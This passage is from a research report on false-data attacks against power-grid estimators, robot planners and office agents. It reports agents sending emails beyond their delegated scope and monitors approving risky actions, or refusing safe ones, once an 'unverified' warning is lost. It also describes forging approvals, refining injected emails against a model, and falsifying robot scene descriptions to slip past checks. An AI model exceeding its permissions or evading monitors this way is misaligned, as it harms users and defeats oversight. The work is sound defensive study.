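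Liu, Ning and Reiter also proved that an attacker who controls any $m - n + 1$ meters can always carry out an undetected attack. Only $n - 1$ readings remain out of the attacker's reach, and $n - 1$ equations cannot determine $n$ unknowns. In the example, any two meters are enough. For the 300-bus system the formula gives 824, which is enough even with the worst possible selection of meters, so an attacker with a better selection may need fewer.

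An attacker who controls the right meters needs far fewer of them, because each meter's reading depends on only a few neighbouring buses. In simulations of the 300-bus system, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that 10 meters were enough in most cases to introduce a chosen error into one chosen state variable. If any error would do, four meters could be enough, and an ordinary computer found such an attack in about 110 milliseconds. When the researchers picked the attacker's meters at random, control of 30% of them allowed an attack in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus system, compared with about 10% on a 118-bus system.

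These results suggest a way to find weak points. *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (Teixeira, Dán and colleagues, 2010) scores each meter by the fewest meters an attacker would have to alter to change its reading undetected. In the three-meter example, every meter scores 2. Operators can use low scores to see where a new or better protected meter would help most.

### Nonlinear grids and attackers who know less

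The proof assumes that readings depend linearly on the state and that the attacker knows $H$, but neither assumption holds exactly in practice. Liu, Ning and Reiter point out that a grid's configuration changes often, through maintenance and unexpected outages, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. They add that experienced operators may notice an anomaly that the software does not detect.

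Engineers call the linear approximation the DC model and the full nonlinear one the AC model. An attack designed with the DC model doesn't quite fit the AC equations, and the mismatch grows with the size of the attack. *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack on Power System State Estimation* (2015) finds that an AC estimator detects a DC attack when $c$ is too large. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) goes further and describes such attacks as easy to detect.

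Teixeira and colleagues tested attacks designed with a linear model on control-centre software that used a nonlinear estimator and a model network of 27 buses. In the cases they studied, the attacks stayed undetected even when they changed the readings by very large amounts. They tested only one network, so the result may not carry over to others, but it shows that an operator should not count on nonlinearity alone to expose a large error.

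An attacker can also use the nonlinear model directly. If $h(x)$ gives the readings that state $x$ should produce, the attacker picks another possible state $x_a$ and adds:

$$a = h(x_a) - h(x)$$

The control centre then receives $h(x_a) + e$, which untampered meters would have sent in state $x_a$. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction on a simulated 14-bus grid with 72 measurements and 27 unknowns, and the residual doesn't change. The attack is harder to construct under the AC model because the changes needed depend on the grid's current state as well as its layout, but the residual test still can't detect them.

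The attacker does not need a complete model of the grid either. *Partial grid false data injection attacks against state estimation* (Margossian, Sayed and colleagues, 2019) proves that knowledge of one section can be enough for an undetectable attack. Similarly, in the 2015 study of AC attacks, the attacker estimates the state of a small region from the measurements available there and calculates false readings to match. Attackers can also learn the system's parameters from recorded measurements, as in *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids*. Keeping the layout secret therefore protects the grid less than securing the meters does.

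Some tests that use more than the current readings can detect attacks that the residual test misses. Hoque and colleagues tried two on the estimated states. The trend test predicts the next state from the recent trend and flags departures from it, but an attacker can evade this test by introducing the error so slowly that the trend adapts. The pattern test learns how states vary together in normal operation and flags combinations that don't fit. On a simulated 118-bus grid, with a target false alarm rate of 5%, the pattern test detected 48% of attacks and the trend test 14% when the false angle grew by 0.02 degrees per step. At 0.05 degrees per step, the pattern test detected all of them.

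This is consistent with the proof because both tests add information about the past. A forged state can agree with every current reading and still be one the grid has never been in. The tests protect the grid only while the forger can neither alter the history nor find a harmful state that looks normal. Hoque and colleagues cite earlier work in which false readings followed the normal pattern closely enough to bypass a detector of this type.

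### Two situations that look the same to an agent

An office agent has no matrix that links its inputs. Someone might email it to request a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if the approval is real and refuse if it is made up. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use this example in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* and prove a result about all such choices.

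Their theorem applies to one action at a time, such as paying the refund, and to one verification set-up, meaning the checks that the agent can run and its budget for running them. Let $w$ be a situation in the world. The theorem uses three definitions:

- $O(w)$ is everything the agent has observed in situation $w$ when it decides. It includes the conversation, memory, tool outputs and results of any checks. Some of this information is verified and the rest is not.
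- $\text{ok}(w)$ equals 1 if the action is appropriate in situation $w$ and 0 if it isn't. The agent need not be able to observe this value.
- $p(o)$ is the probability that the agent acts after observing $o$. An agent that always makes the same choice after the same observation has a probability of 0 or 1.

Now take a legitimate situation $w^{+}$, with $\text{ok}(w^{+}) = 1$, and an attacked situation $w^{-}$, with $\text{ok}(w^{-}) = 0$. The attacker must be able to produce the unverified information in $w^{-}$ by changing only inputs under their control, and the verified evidence must not rule that information out. If $O(w^{+}) = O(w^{-})$ as well, the agent cannot distinguish the two situations. Theorem A.1 states that for every such pair and every way of deciding:

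$$\underbrace{p(O(w^{-}))}_{\text{acts in the attacked situation}} + \underbrace{1 - p(O(w^{+}))}_{\text{blocks the legitimate one}} = 1$$

Both situations give the same observation $o$, so the agent acts with the same probability $p(o)$ in each. The first term is then $p(o)$, the second is $1 - p(o)$, and their sum is 1.

At least one of the two errors must therefore have a probability of one half or more. An agent that pays 90% of these requests pays 90% of the forged ones and blocks 10% of the genuine ones. A more cautious agent pays fewer forged requests but blocks more genuine ones. An agent that always makes the same choice is certain to get one of the two situations wrong.

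The theorem holds however capable the model is, because $p$ can be any rule. But a more capable model could notice a detail that a weaker one overlooks, such as an odd date in a forged email. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because the observations were not identical. The accompanying experiments show that an email assistant will often accept a forged approval, but a convincing forgery may still differ from a genuine message in a way that a more capable model could detect.

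The proof's practical importance depends on whether indistinguishable pairs of situations exist. Liu, Ning and Reiter show how to construct such pairs for a power grid. Suppose three meters report 120 and 30 megawatts on two lines and a total of 150. The lines may really carry 120 and 30 megawatts, or they may carry 100 and 50, with the first two readings forged. Sending 25 more megawatts along the second line is safe in the first situation but exceeds the limit in the second. If only the third meter is protected, the only verified reading is 150 in both situations. Protecting another meter would distinguish them.

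No similar construction covers office agents in general. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their theorem does not prove that a pair exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm decides whether the action is appropriate. They also note that a trusted verifier can remove the ambiguity. If it correctly tells the agent whether the action is appropriate, the observations differ and the theorem no longer applies to that pair.

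A corollary extends the result to agents that can choose among verification set-ups. If each available set-up leaves at least one action with an indistinguishable pair, the trade-off persists whichever one the agent uses. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that this condition will often hold for fully autonomous agents, because attackers can invent an unlimited range of contexts and each verification method covers only some of them.

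They add that attackers can exploit an agent's judgment as well as the facts it relies on. An email might ask the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may take their business elsewhere. Confirming quickly serves the user if this is true, but an attacker could invent the same reason to manipulate the agent into confirming.

The argument is persuasive for an agent that handles any request arriving by email, since nobody can list in advance all the facts that might matter. It is weaker for narrow, high-stakes actions. A company can decide that refunds depend on one fact, whether an approval is recorded in a system the email's sender can't write to. The agent can then ignore what the email claims about approval.

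### What it costs to act, block or check

The theorem gives the two errors equal weight, regardless of how often each situation arises. A wrongly approved payment may cost far more than a delayed one, and most requests may be genuine.

As an illustration, suppose an agent receives many requests that look identical to it and 1% of them are forged. Acting on a genuine request gains 10, acting on a forged one costs 5,000, and blocking yields 0. If the agent always acts, the average result per request is:

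$$0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 5{,}000 = -40.1$$

Blocking everything is better, at 0, but it gives up all the benefit of the genuine requests. Mixing the two doesn't help: an agent that acts half the time loses 20.05 on average. Now suppose that a perfect check is available at a cost of 2 per request. The agent checks every request and acts only on the genuine ones:

$$0.99 \times 10 - 2 = 7.9$$

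Acting without a check only makes sense when forgeries are rare. The next table varies their share and keeps the other figures the same.

| Share of requests forged | Always act | Always block | Check every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.50 | 0 | 8.00 |
| 0.1% | 4.99 | 0 | 7.99 |
| 1% | −40.10 | 0 | 7.90 |

Checking becomes worthwhile once the expected loss from forgeries exceeds the loss from running the check, which happens here when 0.04% of requests are forged. Without a check, blocking becomes the better choice at about 0.2%, or one forged request in 501. These break-even points are not very stable, because attackers who learn that an agent always acts have a reason to send more forgeries.

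An imperfect check can still be useful. In this example, a check that never rejects a genuine request is better than blocking everything if it catches more than 84.2% of forgeries. If it also rejects 5% of genuine requests, it has to catch about 85.2%. Missed forgeries matter much more than false rejections here because one missed forgery cancels the gain from 500 genuine requests.

Limiting the damage can also change the decision. If a payment cap reduced the loss from 5,000 to 500 and left the gain at 10, always acting would yield 4.9 on average with 1% of requests forged, even though the agent would be no better at recognising forgeries.

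### Where a remedy has to come from

If two situations produce identical inputs, no method that uses only those inputs can tell them apart. A stronger planner, a second model that reads the same context, a vote among several models, or more constraints on the same recorded state therefore can't detect false inputs that are identical to those a real situation would produce. These measures can still reduce ordinary mistakes and catch careless forgeries.

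A remedy has to add information that differs between the two situations. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention cryptographic proof of a sender's identity, asking the user, and comparing claims with external records. Each covers a particular kind of forgery. For example, a digital signature on a meter reading would stop an attacker from altering it undetected on the way to the control centre. This is a real weakness, since Teixeira and colleagues describe measurements travelling over unencrypted channels. The signature would not help if someone had tampered with the meter itself, because the meter would sign the false reading.

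As with the tank's float switch, the added information only has to show whether the proposed action is safe. Before approving the plan to send 25 megawatts along the second line, the system must check that the line now carries no more than 35. One protected meter on that line could confirm this, even if every other reading could still be forged.

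## Experiments on robots given a false description of their surroundings

A robot whose planner is a language model usually reads a written description of the scene, which other software assembles from cameras, maps and a log of the task so far. When researchers falsified parts of that description, the planners they tested usually acted on the false information. The main study included no plan check, so it shows how false entries produce a wrong plan but not whether a check would have stopped it.

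### What the planner reads

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, divide the description that a planner receives at step $t$ into four parts:

$$S_t = \langle O_t, R_t, Q_t, F_t \rangle$$

$O_t$ lists the objects and their attributes, such as a pan and its temperature. $R_t$ lists relations, such as which shelf the pan is on. $Q_t$ covers what the robot can do with each object (its affordances) and rules about the stage of the task, such as opening a drawer before putting anything in it. $F_t$ is feedback on earlier steps, such as a report that a grasp failed. The planner uses all four and the user's instruction to produce a plan, which other software turns into movements.

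The description of a robot's surroundings can be little more than a list. In *PerceptTwin* (2026), the planner receives a description of the robot, the task, and a set of names and values for the initial state. The list then changes as the robot works. In the usual loop, as described in the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), perception software observes the outcome of each action and passes it to the planner, which can then detect a failure and correct the plan. This feedback may expose a false entry in the list, but an attacker can also falsify the feedback.

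Suppose a kitchen has two pans, one hot and one cold, and a user asks the robot to take the cold one to a child at the table. Someone has swapped the pans' temperatures in the list the planner uses. The planner chooses the pan listed as cold, as the user asked, but that pan is the hot one. The list looks normal because it still contains one hot pan and one cold pan. The feedback doesn't reveal the error either, because the robot does reach the pan, close its gripper and arrive at the table.

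A plan check could miss the error too. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which simulates a plan before the robot moves. SafeGate tracks which objects are hot or sharp and how far the robot is from people, so it could enforce a rule against carrying hot objects near a person. But if it took the temperatures from the falsified list, it would simulate carrying a cold pan to the table and find no violation.

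### How the main experiment worked

Liu, Wang and colleagues call their attack environment state-text injection, or ESTI. The attacker chooses a goal, such as making the robot pick up a different object, and cannot change it after seeing the planner's response. The attacker can alter a limited number of entries in the description, all relevant to that goal, but cannot change the user's instruction, the language model, the software that carries out the plan, or the objects themselves. The false entries can refer only to objects and actions that exist in the scene.

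The false entries must also not conflict with one another. This formal condition is slightly weaker than the consistency of the forged tank log, because the false entries may still conflict with entries the attacker left unchanged.

The researchers assume that false information has already entered the description, whether through manipulated perception, a corrupted map or incorrect feedback, and do not specify how an attacker would gain access to it. The success rates therefore describe what happens once the description is false and do not measure how likely an attacker is to get that far.

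The tests used three simulated settings. ProgPrompt writes short programs for a robot in a simulated home, VoxPoser guides a simulated robot arm, and AI2-THOR provides indoor rooms with objects that an agent can pick up and use. In each setting, the researchers tried three language models as the planner: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen-3.6-Plus. They ran every task under three conditions:

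- In the clean condition, the planner received the original description.
- In the control condition, the researchers added harmless text that matched the attack text in length and style.
- In the attack condition, the planner received the false entries.

The researchers repeated each condition three times, averaged the results, and calculated two attack success rates. The planning rate is the share of runs in which the plan adopted the attacker's goal, and the execution rate is the share in which the simulator's final state met that goal. Both rates exclude tasks that the robot failed under clean conditions.

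That exclusion removed many runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 69.3% of clean tasks in AI2-THOR but only 25.3% with VoxPoser. The published percentages are consistent with 150 runs for each combination of model and setting, so each rate would be based on between 38 and 105 runs.

### How often the planners followed the false description

Each cell below gives the planning rate followed by the execution rate.

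| Planner | ProgPrompt | VoxPoser | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% / 47.1% | 97.4% / 42.1% | 100% / 48.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 98.2% / 63.6% | 91.4% / 41.4% | 47.6% / 34.3% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 91.1% / 44.4% | 100% / 48.4% | 100% / 50.5% |

In eight of the nine combinations, the attacker's goal entered the plan more than 90% of the time. The exception was GPT-5.6-luna in AI2-THOR, at 47.6%. The same model was easy to mislead in the other two settings, so its resistance in AI2-THOR may depend as much on how it receives the description as on the model itself.

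In the examples that Liu, Wang and colleagues show, the robot picked up a tomato instead of bread, moved the wrong block to the centre of a board, and put away a cup instead of a book. The plans were coherent, and the robot carried them out. None of these outcomes would injure anyone. The study measured whether the attacker got a chosen result, and whether such a result causes physical harm depends on what the robot is handling.

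The researchers also gave the planner the same goals in the form of commands, which is ordinary prompt injection. With Qwen-3.6-Plus in AI2-THOR, commands had a planning rate of 5.8%, against 100% for false facts. A planner can therefore reject most injected commands and still plan from a false description. The gap was smaller elsewhere. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, commands averaged 80.5% across the three settings, against 99.1% for false facts.

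The paper reports that ESTI outperformed the best alternative attack by up to 89.32 percentage points in planning and 43.69 in execution. Both maximums come from Qwen-3.6-Plus in AI2-THOR. With the same model and VoxPoser, ESTI's execution rate was 48.4% and the best alternative's was 46.8%, apparently a difference of one run.

Harmless text of similar length usually had little effect on the original task, which suggests that the content of the false entries caused the change. In AI2-THOR, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 70.7% of tasks with the harmless text and 69.3% without it. But in ProgPrompt, Qwen-3.6-Plus improved from 30.0% to 50.7% with the harmless text.

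When the researchers no longer required the false entries to be consistent with each other, the planning rate fell from 100% to 37.5% and the execution rate from 48.1% to 25.0%. The planner was evidently less likely to act on a description whose false entries didn't fit together, even though it had no separate consistency test. Consistent false entries are also harder to detect by comparison.

False descriptions may also be hard to detect from the robot's behaviour. In ProgPrompt with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ESTI changed the sequence of actions less than the injected commands did (3.01 against 4.59 on the study's measure of deviation), yet it achieved the attacker's goal more often. A monitor that looks for unusual sequences would therefore have had a smaller deviation to detect.

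About half of the misled plans failed during execution. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor plans, objects out of reach, missing actions and unmet preconditions. These are limitations of the planners and simulators rather than deliberate defences. If that explanation is right, a more capable robot would probably complete more of the attacker's plans.

### What the experiment did not test

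The study did not measure how long a false belief lasted across planning steps. Some attacks altered only the description the planner read before its first step, while others altered task rules or feedback at a chosen later event. Comparing planning and execution rates shows how many attacks reached the final state, but not whether accurate feedback corrected the planner along the way or the error grew. The researchers leave long tasks, in which feedback may compound the effects, to future work.

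They tested no defence either. For future work, they propose tracking where each entry came from, comparing different kinds of sensor data, and verifying actions during execution.

The study also had no plan check between the planner and the robot. It shows planners being misled, so the claim that a checker would have approved the same plans is an inference.

The inference is strong for rules that depend on a falsified entry. RoboGuard, for example, can derive the wrong rule from a false map. It is weaker for a check that compares the plan with the user's own words. Such a check could flag a plan that names a tomato when the user asked for bread, unless it also used the falsified description to decide which object is the bread.

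*GARV* (2026) shows that a checker can approve a bad plan when a description doesn't match reality, although in this case the description lacked detail and was not forged. RoboGuard approved two plans that named a safe destination but whose routes crossed a forbidden construction area.

### False obstacles and false sightings

Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, falsified range readings instead of the finished description. The robot uses a laser sensor to measure distances in all directions. Software divides the readings into eight sectors, labels each sector clear or close, and gives the result to the language model as the robot's current state.

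The experiment tested three patterns of false obstacle readings on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 30 runs of each. A single false obstacle ahead made the robot turn. False obstacles on every side made it stop. It also stopped when the readings showed obstacles everywhere except straight ahead, although it could have driven forward. All 90 runs gave the result the attacker wanted.

Dorzhiev considers this the expected result for a controller that never compares its readings with other evidence. The model responded to those obstacles as a sensible driver would. A monitor that compared the command with the recorded surroundings would approve it, and the logs would look normal. The filter that Dorzhiev tested against prompt injection inspects incoming messages, so it does not check the range readings.

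Dorzhiev acknowledges that an attacker who can send false readings in this unsecured system can also send commands straight to the motors, and notes that authenticating the messages between components would block both. False readings are still worth studying because they are harder to notice than strange motor commands. The experiment used fabricated messages without a live sensor feed and tested only one model on this attack. All three patterns added obstacles. Hiding a real obstacle would be a more dangerous test because it could cause a collision.

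A false report of an obstacle can affect more than one robot. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) studies such a report that appears to come from a safety authority. The robots share a planner that reserves space for each in turn, so rerouting one can constrain those planned after it, including some whose paths never cross the supposed obstacle.

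Some planners have a built-in monitor that compares what the planner predicted with what the camera shows next. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor in a planner called LeWorldModel reliably flagged a single altered image but missed roughly half of the sequences that were altered consistently. The monitor could not detect an altered image of the goal.

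A planner can sometimes handle accidental errors by accounting for uncertainty. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), a robot has to put a book on a shelf, and the camera image makes it look as if the robot already holds the book. A planner that treats this as fact sends the robot to the shelf with an empty gripper, and the task fails. The alternative planner allows for both possibilities. Its plan has the robot try to place the book, then fetch it and place it again, which works whether or not the robot was holding the book at the start.

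That approach works without knowing which state is true, as long as one plan is safe in both. But there may be no such plan for a dangerous action, and a forger who makes the false state look certain may remove the doubt that prompted the caution.

### How little research there is

ESTI and RIPA belong to a small literature. In a survey of 58 attacks, Liu and six colleagues found only 4 in the category that covers a robot's picture of the world, and that category also includes its location and its sense of its own position. All seven also worked on ESTI, which is not in their count.

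Less is known about false descriptions than even those four records suggest, because none of them involves an attack on only the robot's picture of the world. Two concern backdoors, in which someone trains a hidden behaviour into a model so that a particular situation triggers it later. The description that triggers a backdoor may be accurate. The other two are RIPA and an attack on a model that predicts how a scene will develop.

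The count leaves out some relevant work because the survey classifies an attack mainly by the first part of the system it compromises. An attack on a camera can also give the planner a false description, but the survey lists it under perception, which has 29 records. Researchers therefore know more about fooling individual sensors than about what happens once a false fact has entered the shared description. Liu and colleagues observe that researchers use that description to make safety decisions more often than they study how someone could corrupt it.

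### Simulated robots and physical ones

ESTI altered the description after the perception software had produced it, so the simulations skipped the stage at which a physical robot might detect a disagreement among its camera, laser sensor and touch sensors. Extra sensors may expose a forgery that fools only the camera, but they do not help if the attacker edits the combined description, unless a later component compares it with the original readings.

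Liu, Wang and colleagues also ran a demonstration on a real humanoid robot. The user asked it to follow a set route once and return to its starting point. Given the false description, the robot left the route partway and walked towards a computer. This confirms that false text can change a physical robot's movements. But the planner received no camera images, and the researchers wrote its description of the room by hand, so the demonstration doesn't show that anyone could get false information past the robot's sensors.

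Physical conditions could make an attack harder or easier. Liu and colleagues warn that simulators often idealise vision, movement, communication delays and emergency stops. An unexpected weight in the gripper might reveal that the robot has picked up the wrong object, but noisy sensors would force any comparison to use a wider tolerance, so larger falsifications could go undetected. The survey recommends large tests in simulation, then tests with realistic sensor conditions, and finally tests on a complete physical robot with an independent emergency stop.

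Physical robots may also have protections that the simulations left out. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues for one gate that checks the plan and another close to the motors, because even a sound plan can become unsafe when something disturbs the robot or its estimate of its own state drifts. A limit on force or speed near the motors would apply even if the description of the room were false. It could soften a collision with a person missing from the map, but the robot could still carry the hot pan to the child without exceeding the limit.

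## Experiments on office agents given false facts or permissions

Many rules for office agents concern permission. An agent may pay a refund only if a manager has approved it, or reply to a supplier only if the user has asked it to. For a refund $x$, the rule is:

$$\text{pay}(x) \rightarrow \text{approved}(x)$$

A forger can satisfy the refund rule by getting a false approval into the context. The rule still applies, whereas a false battery reading switched off the phone's brightness rule.

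How easy it is to fake an approval depends on where the check gets it from. A forger would have to break into a protected approvals database, but anyone can write "approved" in an email. In most of the experiments on office agents, a language model reads the claim in an email, a summary or a stored note and decides whether to act on it.

### Two emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who proved that an agent can't avoid both kinds of error when two situations look identical to it, also tested how agents handle claims of permission. They had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails to a user whose assistant can read the inbox and send replies. The emails in each pair differ in only one clause. In one pair, a colleague in the contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement. In one version, the colleague claims that company policy has already authorised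 the assistant to send acknowledgements. In the neutral version, the colleague mentions only that an automated reply would be fine.

The emails contain none of the usual injection phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Both versions mention the assistant, so a filter can't separate them by looking for that word.

The researchers ran all 8,400 emails through Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two Meta classifiers that score text for signs of prompt injection. They measured each classifier's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen email with the authority claim scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard got 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 got 0.59.

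The result is unsurprising because the emails leave out the wording these classifiers detect. The classifiers also had only the email as input. In real offices some claims of prior approval are true, and a filter cannot identify them without information about what the user had authorised.

The assistants did have that information. Under narrow delegation, the user asked only for a task such as summarising pending messages, so the assistant should not have replied to anyone. Under broad delegation, the user asked it to send replies, such as confirming receipt of contracts. The table shows how often two assistants sent an email. SecAlign-70B is a Llama model with extra training to resist prompt injection.

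| Assistant | Narrow, neutral email | Narrow, authority claim | Broad, neutral email | Broad, authority claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Under narrow delegation, the agent should never reply. Llama replied to about half of neutral emails, and the false claim raised that rate by only 4.2 percentage points. Most of the error therefore came from Llama overstepping the user's instruction, which it did even without a forged permission.

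SecAlign overstepped more often, despite its training. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training targeted the typical form of injected commands, or that it assumed agents should never act on outside text, whereas the system prompt sometimes allowed this.

That system prompt also encouraged replies by telling the assistant to send any appropriate email without first asking the user, who was the simplest source of independent evidence. The unwanted emails were often routine confirmations, so these rates are weak evidence of how readily an agent would make a wrong payment.

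The same two models sent nothing in response to 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier public challenge. In that test, the user asked for a summary and a warning about anything suspicious. Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. As with the robot planners, a plausible false statement could still mislead models that resisted injected commands.

### When an attacker can revise the email

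Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, handled the original emails well. Under narrow delegation, the authority claim led it to reply in 0.67% of scenarios (1 in 150).

The researchers then automated the attacker. One language model wrote an email, another judged the assistant's reaction, and the first used that feedback to rewrite it. Each scenario allowed three independent series of up to 15 emails, and a single unauthorised reply counted as a success. The attack succeeded in 145 of the 150 scenarios (96.7%).

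The successful emails generally made it unclear who had given the permission. In one example, the assistant correctly treated the permission as a claim by the sender when reasoning about the original email. After the revisions, it treated the same permission as the user's own instruction. The assistant was still trying to follow the user's wishes, but it was wrong about what the user had said.

Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase. The attacker could make up to 45 attempts, compared with one in the baseline, but its first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The attacker had also read the assistant's system prompt and could see how the assistant reacted. A stranger might not have access to the prompt and normally wouldn't see the reactions, but they could refine their emails on another model first. The emails refined against Sonnet 4.6 worked without further changes on GPT-5.4 (63.3%),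 GPT-5.2 (89.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%).

In a variant of the experiment, the attacker could use arguments, such as the harm a delay would cause, but could not invent approvals. This rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6 but worked in 79.0% of cases on GPT-5.2. The attacking model sometimes broke the restriction and claimed that the user had agreed, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the 79.0% figure as exploratory.

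### Vague permission and explicit limits

Agents can exceed their permissions even when no one makes a false claim. In 300 scenarios, a user let an agent handle one type of request from a particular sender, who later asked for something outside that scope. When no earlier exchanges showed what the permission covered, Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After one to ten legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The models still carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests, so they had not simply become less willing to act.

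Another 100 scenarios included two requests in one email thread. The agent had permission for an internal task, such as updating a tracker, but not for a message to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed their sign-off, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 sent none, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%.

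Stating the limit therefore prevented most of these mistakes. But a forger then knows to fake a sign-off, because that is now the one thing the agent needs. A company that writes such a rule also has to decide what counts as proof of a sign-off.

### What a monitor does when a warning disappears

Office agents often work in chains. A planner proposes an action, a second model summarises the proposal, a memory module shortens the summary, and a monitor reads the shortened version and approves or refuses the action. The monitor is a plan check in which a language model makes the decision.

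Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied chains that keep a claim of approval but lose the warning that nobody has verified it. Hu wrote 40 risky requests, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard or issuing a $480 refund. Each would be legitimate with verified authorisation. Sixteen safe requests, such as adding a new colleague to a shared calendar, tested for excessive caution. The monitor saw each request in four versions:

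- **No claim:** the request alone.
- **Warning present:** the request, plus a note marked "UNVERIFIED" that the planner asserts the action is authorised.
- **Warning lost:** the request, plus the bare statement that the action is authorised.
- **Verified:** the request, plus the same statement marked "VERIFIED".

Eleven language models acted as monitors. For the nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the approval rate is the average probability the model assigned to approving. For the two hosted models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, it is the share of approvals among five sampled answers per request. The table gives the rates for the risky requests.

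| Monitor | No claim | Warning present | Warning lost | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30.4% | 64.8% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67.3% | 78.1% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
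| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.0% | 83.0% | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2% | 88.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the warning, Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the risky requests and Qwen2.5-14B approved 9%. Without it, they approved 60% and 98%, about as often as when the note described the authorisation as verified. They evidently treated the lack of a warning much like a confirmation.

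The warning made Qwen2.5-14B more cautious than it was when nobody claimed authorisation. The model approved 75% of the risky requests with no claim, but only 9% with the claim and the warning. The warning also reduced approval of safe requests, from 70% to 40% on Llama-3.1-8B.

Six of the monitors largely ignored the warning from the start, so preserving it would not have helped them. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-3B, which approved 4% of the risky requests without a claim and 99% with a claim marked as unverified.

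One author wrote the risky requests, but an unsupported claim also raised approval of requests written by others. Hu took items from two existing safety benchmarks and added a note that a supervisor had reported the action as authorised. On 754 harmful requests from WildGuard, average approval across nine open-weight monitors rose from 15.6% to 29.8%. On 250 unsafe tool actions from ATBench, it rose from 53.0% to 73.5%.

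Most of the monitors were small. The largest open-weight model in the main experiment had 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini was old by July 2026. The rates may therefore poorly predict how the strongest current models would behave as monitors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash nonetheless showed one of the largest jumps, from 6% to 98.5%.

### How ordinary summaries lose the warning

The warning can disappear even without an attacker. Hu gave ordinary summarisers and memory modules claims of authorisation that were marked as unverified. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 then labelled each output according to whether a reader could still tell that nobody had verified the authorisation.

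The five summarisers lost this information in 10% to 13% of 60 outputs, depending on which model did the labelling. Most of the losses came from the smallest summariser. Memory modules lost it much more often. Across five models and 250 notes, the rate ranged from 36% with Mistral-7B to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B. The same Llama model had kept the information in all 12 of its summaries, which suggests that qualifications are especially likely to be lost when text is compressed into a short memory note.

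These figures depend on the models that did the labelling. The two labellers agreed on 56 of the 60 summaries. GPT-4o-mini, which Hu also tried as a labeller, classed 75% of the same summaries as having lost the information.

Hu then ran a complete chain with a Qwen2.5-1.5B summariser, a Qwen2.5-7B memory module and three alternative monitors. The table compares the original marked note with the note the chain produced.

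| Monitor | Risky requests approved, original note | Risky requests approved, after the chain | Safe requests refused, original note | Safe requests refused, after the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

With the original note, Qwen2.5-14B refused every request, including the safe ones. After the chain, it refused none of the safe requests and approved 57% of the risky ones. The chain had removed what made the monitor cautious without making it better at distinguishing safe requests from risky ones.

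A better summariser helped only a little. When Hu replaced the small summariser with Llama-3.1-8B, 98% of summaries kept wording about the claim's status, up from 59%, but two of the monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. Typical summaries stated in the main clause that the action was authorised and mentioned briefly at the end that verification was unavailable, so this remark no longer clearly applied to the claim.

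A lost warning is harder to notice than many clerical errors. When the clerk lost the tank's delivery note, the level sensor contradicted the log. But when a note is shortened so that it drops the warning and describes an action as authorised, nothing else the monitor reads contradicts it. An attacker could exploit this by making an unsupported claim and waiting for the chain to drop the warning.

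### Ways to keep the warning attached

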